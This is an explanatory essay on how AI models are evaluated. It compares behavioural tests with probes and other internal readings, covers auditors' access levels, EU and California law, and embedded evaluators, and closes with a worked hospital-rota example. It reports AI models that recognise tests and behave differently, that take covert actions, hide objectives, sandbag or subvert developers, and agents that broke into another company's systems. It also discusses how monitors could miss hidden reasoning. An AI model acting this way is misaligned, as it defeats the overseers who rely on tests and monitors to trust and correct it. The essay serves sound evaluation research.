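A reading of a network's inside can add information, much as a blood test can. Doctors may check a new test on patients who are obviously ill and then use it on people who have no symptoms yet. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study of reasoning models in which a probe's reading for refusal fell sharply partway through the reasoning, before the model began its answer. The final answer alone would have shown that the model complied, but not when the change happened. A developer could use the timing to decide which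 part of the process to correct.

The blood test is useful only if the link between the blood and the illness also holds in people without symptoms. The same uncertainty applies to probes, and it is greatest where an examiner most needs them. She wants to detect lies she cannot recognise herself, but she can train and check a lie detector only on lies she can recognise. The probes that failed on negated sentences and the detectors that failed on trained-in lying had both done well on the kind of example used to build them.

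Planted faults partly avoid this problem, because the examiner knows about them from the model's training. But Sheshadri and colleagues still had to confirm that their training had worked, so they gave each model 50 situations designed to bring out the hidden behaviour and scored its responses. Planted faults may also differ from those that arise by accident. Success in AuditBench varied greatly with the planting method, so results from one kind of planted fault may not apply even to another kind.

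An inspector can also check a reading by intervening on the network. If she thinks that certain activations represent a suspicion of being tested, she can predict what the model will do when she suppresses them. A behaviourist would point out that the evidence is still behaviour, but it comes from an altered network, and an examiner without access to the activations could not have observed it. The prediction can fail even if the reading fitted all the model's ordinary responses.

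An internal reading adds more to a behavioural test when the two make different mistakes. Suppose a test misses 20% of dangerous models and a probe also misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of dangerous models get past both. If the probe learned from the same tests and misses exactly the same models, 20% still get through and the probe adds nothing. To estimate the overlap, an examiner needs many models whose faults she knows from another source. Taylor and colleagues had ten models, counting those from a practice round, and say this was too few to estimate how often their methods work.

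## How evaluators match the evidence to the claim

Evaluators can rarely choose their evidence freely. A company deciding whether to release a model has the model's weights, its training records and a deadline, while an outside examiner may have only a few weeks and be able only to prompt the model. Evaluators therefore often have to ask which claims the available evidence can support.

### Why most evaluation is still behavioural

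NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators typically judge AI systems by their responses. Business Standard reports that the leading developers do much the same. OpenAI combines automated tests with expert reviews, and Google DeepMind combines automated tests with attempts by specialists to get round a model's safeguards.

Behavioural tests are easy to run, and their results are easy to compare. An examiner can put the same 1,000 questions to models from five companies and rank the scores. To compare the models' internals, she would have to train a separate probe for each model, because each one stores its features in different directions, and even then the five readings might not mean the same thing.

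Companies also guard their weights as trade secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators likewise need to keep their held-out questions secret from the developer. Methods for examining a model's internals often mislead even when an evaluator has full access, so many evaluators work on better behavioural tests instead.

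In a November 2026 paper summarised by Business Standard, Anthropic recommended several improvements, including judging whole conversations and failing the model if it gives a harmful answer at any point. If 1% of a model's replies are harmful, independently of one another, it would score 99% on a test of single replies but would get through a twenty-reply conversation without a harmful answer only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

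Better tests can still miss failures that appear in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by staff of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI therefore paused access and built new tests based on what it had learned.

### Which claims responses can support

Seth and Sankarapu argued in May 2026 that laws and company promises now rely on behavioural tests for claims that such tests cannot support. They match claims to evidence as follows:

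| Claim | Behavioural evidence | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or robustness stays within stated limits | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a certain capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

The second row is the easiest to defend. If a model without tools solves a hundred fresh problems, it can solve problems of that kind, however it does so. The table has no row for the claim that a model lacks a capability, which is much harder to support because a low score might reflect poor prompts or a model that deliberately underperformed. Elsewhere in the paper, Seth and Sankarapu include limits on catastrophic capability among the claims that behavioural tests cannot verify.

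They argue for the last two rows by pointing out that a model hiding an objective during tests leaves the same record as a model that has none. Similarly, a model whose hidden objective escapes a probe gives the same reading as a model without one. Present internal methods therefore cannot prove that a model has no hidden objective either, so evidence marked "needed" in the table is not necessarily enough.

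Seth and Sankarapu accept this. They say that internal methods are too immature to fill the gap alone, and they regard the risk of replacing one weak assurance with another as the strongest objection to their proposal. Their answer is a voluntary trial that combines three kinds of evidence:

- a probe that predicts when the model will show the property in question;
- an experiment that replaces activations to find the components responsible;
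- a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the components emerged during safety training.

An independent body would set the pass marks in advance. For example, the probe would have to rank a random case with the property above a random case without it at least 95% of the time. The verifier would repeat the work on a sealed computer that kept the weights secret, within a fixed computing limit such as one day on one advanced chip, and would publish the result even if it was a failure. Seth and Sankarapu think the probes and some smaller experiments are feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For models with more than about 400 billion, they call the full set of experiments aspirational.

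Their example of a suitable claim is that a model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons. This claim is about the model's responses. The trial requires that the verifier be able to check every claim on held-out cases, and "The model has no hidden objective" can't be checked this way until someone says what the objective might be and how it would show. Evaluators might therefore learn a good deal about probes from the trial without testing the claims in the last two rows of the table.

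A more modest version of the table seems right to me. Both behavioural and internal evidence can make a hidden objective less likely, and internal evidence adds most if it catches models that behavioural tests miss. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their view if trials showed that internal evidence was no better than well-designed behavioural tests at exposing misaligned models. In AuditBench, the most successful tools worked from outside, which is some evidence in that direction, though only for planted faults.

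### Levels of access

Stephen Casper and colleagues distinguished several kinds of access in 2024, which determine what evidence an outside auditor can collect:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Responses to inputs she chooses | Measure accuracy on fresh problems |
| Grey-box | Some internal numbers, such as the probability of each token | See how close the model came to another answer |
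| White-box | Weights and activations, and the ability to alter or retrain the model | Train probes, replace activations, try to restore a suppressed skill |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results | Find out what training rewarded |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other kinds of access, since an auditor could read every training record without being able to run the model. Apollo Research wrote in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), a note on the paper of the same name, that it wanted evaluations to establish both whether a model shows a behaviour and why.

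More access can improve behavioural experiments too. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's o3 in which researchers edited the model's chain of thought. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. The researchers measured only o3's behaviour, but an ordinary customer could not have run the experiment because it requires permission to rewrite the model's reasoning.

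Apollo argues that evaluators should now assume a model always recognises a test and that this always affects the result. It asks for access to raw chains of thought and activations, permission to retrain models, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants outside evaluators to be able to suppress test recognition if the developer does so in its own experiments.

The o3 experiment is good evidence for giving evaluators that kind of control. It does not justify assuming a large effect in every model, especially as Google DeepMind has found that recognising an artificial setting does not reliably improve behaviour. Apollo may be right that training suppresses signals in activations less easily than signs in a model's text, but the activation-based lie detectors that AISI tested did much worse on models whose training had included lying. Apollo also has an interest in wider access, since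 its business is evaluating models.

### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial tests, in which people try to make the model misbehave. The article does not explicitly require evaluators to inspect the network's internals.

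A code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, is more specific. According to Apollo Research, signatories must evaluate models rigorously, reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers or sandbags, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. Under the code, adequate access for a company's own evaluators includes the chain of thought and, "as appropriate", activations and other internal numbers. The code therefore recognises internal evidence but does not specify which claims require it. Apollo wants official guidelines to define what access counts as state of the art.

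California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish their procedures for assessing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company can meet these duties with behavioural evidence, as long as it reports that evidence honestly.

Seth and Sankarapu rate the two laws by whether an independent examiner could check companies' claims under them. They think special access arrangements could close the gap for Article 55, but that SB 53 presumes access that outside examiners currently lack. SB 53 does not require an independent examiner to verify the developer's conclusions, so a company could comply fully even if outsiders could not check them. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge this, and say that a poor rating does not mean the law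 is badly drafted.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies proposed letting independent evaluators work inside their companies, with access like an employee's. The companies also signed a White House accord that month in which, NPR reports, they promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Both commitments are voluntary.

The proposal for embedded evaluators followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the break-in, because it happened much earlier in development. A model may do harm while only the company's staff are using it. The danger also depends partly on the company's monitoring and its response to warnings,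 which evaluators cannot discover by prompting the finished model.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. The arrangements so far vary a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models and tests, raw chains of thought, records of past runs |
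| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | No veto over findings on risks, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the details of METR's agreement. METR does not have access to the model's architecture, which presumably rules out some kinds of internal inspection. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the other agreement, which covers six weeks from early December. Transluce, a nonprofit, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who objects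 that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that evaluators' access produces useful results. An evaluator learns nothing from access alone, and the auditor in AuditBench sometimes did not use even good evidence.

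Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes starting from the developer's safety claims and trying to verify or falsify each one. Apollo is doing something like this at OpenAI, where, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work for four months. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will assess, in which "subversion" means working covertly against the developer's intentions:

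- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Each claim needs different evidence. The first depends on training records, the second on responses to tests, and the third on logs of real use and how much OpenAI's monitors miss. The claim about detectable reasoning supports the rest of the argument, because clean tests and logs are much stronger evidence if a subversive model could not hide its reasoning. Assessors could test that claim with planted subversion, though they would also have to consider subversion that needs no written reasoning.

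None of this necessarily involves reading activations. Goodfire, another assessor named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, will analyse models' internals during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

### What three developers report

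Developers describe how they tested a model in system cards or similar documents. Those for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini models rely on internal readings to different degrees. The table lists some of their findings and assessments, as Apollo Research and Business Standard describe them.

| Model | Finding or assessment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
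| Claude Mythos Preview | It said it might be in a test 0.8% of the time | Responses |
| Claude Mythos Preview | It recognised a test without saying so 6.5% of the time | Internal readings |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Some misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed signs of test recognition | Responses after an internal change |
| GPT-5.5 | It speculated in words that it was in a test | Responses |
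| Gemini models | Separate assessments of content safety and advanced capabilities | Mainly responses to automated tests and to people trying to defeat the safeguards |

Anthropic's figure of 6.5% is about eight times the rate at which the model mentioned being tested, so an examiner who read only its text would have missed most of the cases that the internal tools flagged. How many of those cases were real depends on the tools' error rates. If the tools catch 90% of real cases and wrongly flag 2% of the others, a figure of 6.5% implies a true rate of about 5.1%. If they instead wrongly flag 6% of the others, the true rate is about 0.6%.

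The experiment that suppressed test recognition is easier to interpret, because it shows a change in the model's behaviour. But it supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that ordinary tests somewhat understated certain kinds of misbehaviour. It cannot show that the altered model's behaviour in tests included everything it would do in use.

Google DeepMind also relied on responses in its safety case for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it was claiming that the model lacked a capability. Responses are weaker evidence that a capability is absent than that it is present.

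### Three claims about one model

Suppose that a hospital is considering a language model for drawing up nurses' weekly rotas. Each rota has to satisfy rules such as "nobody works a day shift straight after a night shift", and an ordinary computer program can check whether it does. The supplier makes three claims about the model. (All the results and error rates below are invented.)

**The model can solve at least 90% of the hospital's rota problems.** The examiner draws 1,000 problems at random from the hospital's wards, gives them to the model and has the program check the answers. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. A score of at least 94.3% supports the claim, a score below 85.7% counts against it, and a score in between is inconclusive.

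If the model solves 960 problems, its true rate is probably at least 91.7%. The hospital can be confident in the claim as long as its wards and the model stay much the same. Inspecting the network would add little here.

**It solves them by a general method.** The examiner now rewrites 200 of the problems so that nurses become kilns and shifts become glazes. The rules keep the same logical form, so a correct rota for the nurses becomes a correct plan for the kilns once she changes the names. A model with a general method should do about equally well on both versions. If it solves 95% of the originals but only 60% of the rewritten problems, it probably depends on the familiar wording. She should also try larger wards and unfamiliar rules, since a method might work with new names but fail on new structures.

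With white-box access, she could look for activations that represent how many hours each nurse has left. If she changes one nurse's figure in those activations from eight hours to zero and the model stops giving that nurse shifts, she has good evidence about one step of the method. If nothing changes, her account of that step is probably wrong, but the model may have another general method. If all these tests give good results, she can be fairly confident that the method is general over the range she tried, but she still could not say how it would handle a kind of rule that nobody had thought to include.

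**It has no hidden objective.** This claim is too vague to test until the examiner names some objectives. For example, the model might favour a certain agency that supplies temporary nurses. She can swap the names of two agencies in several hundred problems and see whether the bookings follow the name. If they do, even when price and quality are equal, the model is biased towards that agency, and she would have to find out whether the bias comes from an objective or just an association in its training text. If the bookings never follow the name, she can put an upper limit on how often this bias appears under the conditions of her test.

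To check for objectives she has not thought of, she needs the training records, an audit with internal tools and continued monitoring of the model in use. Evidence against the claim could include an undisclosed reward for bookings during training, or a pattern of favouritism that appears only when she suppresses the model's recognition that it is being tested.

A clean audit leaves less confidence than it seems to. Suppose that she starts with a 5% suspicion that the model has some hidden objective. Similar audits find 60% of planted objectives and raise a false alarm about 10% of honest models. After a clean audit, the probability of a hidden objective is

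(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 2.3%

If audits find only 20% of objectives that arise by accident, the figure is about 4.5%, hardly lower than her starting figure. To choose confidently between the two figures, she needs models whose accidental objectives are already known.

The hospital may not need to settle the claim to use the model safely. It could have the checking program reject any rota that breaks a rule, require a manager to approve every agency booking, and give the model no other powers. Seth and Sankarapu point out that controls like these limit risk only while they work, whereas internal evidence concerns the model itself. The controls may be enough for rotas, but they would be much harder to rely on if the model also wrote the checking program.
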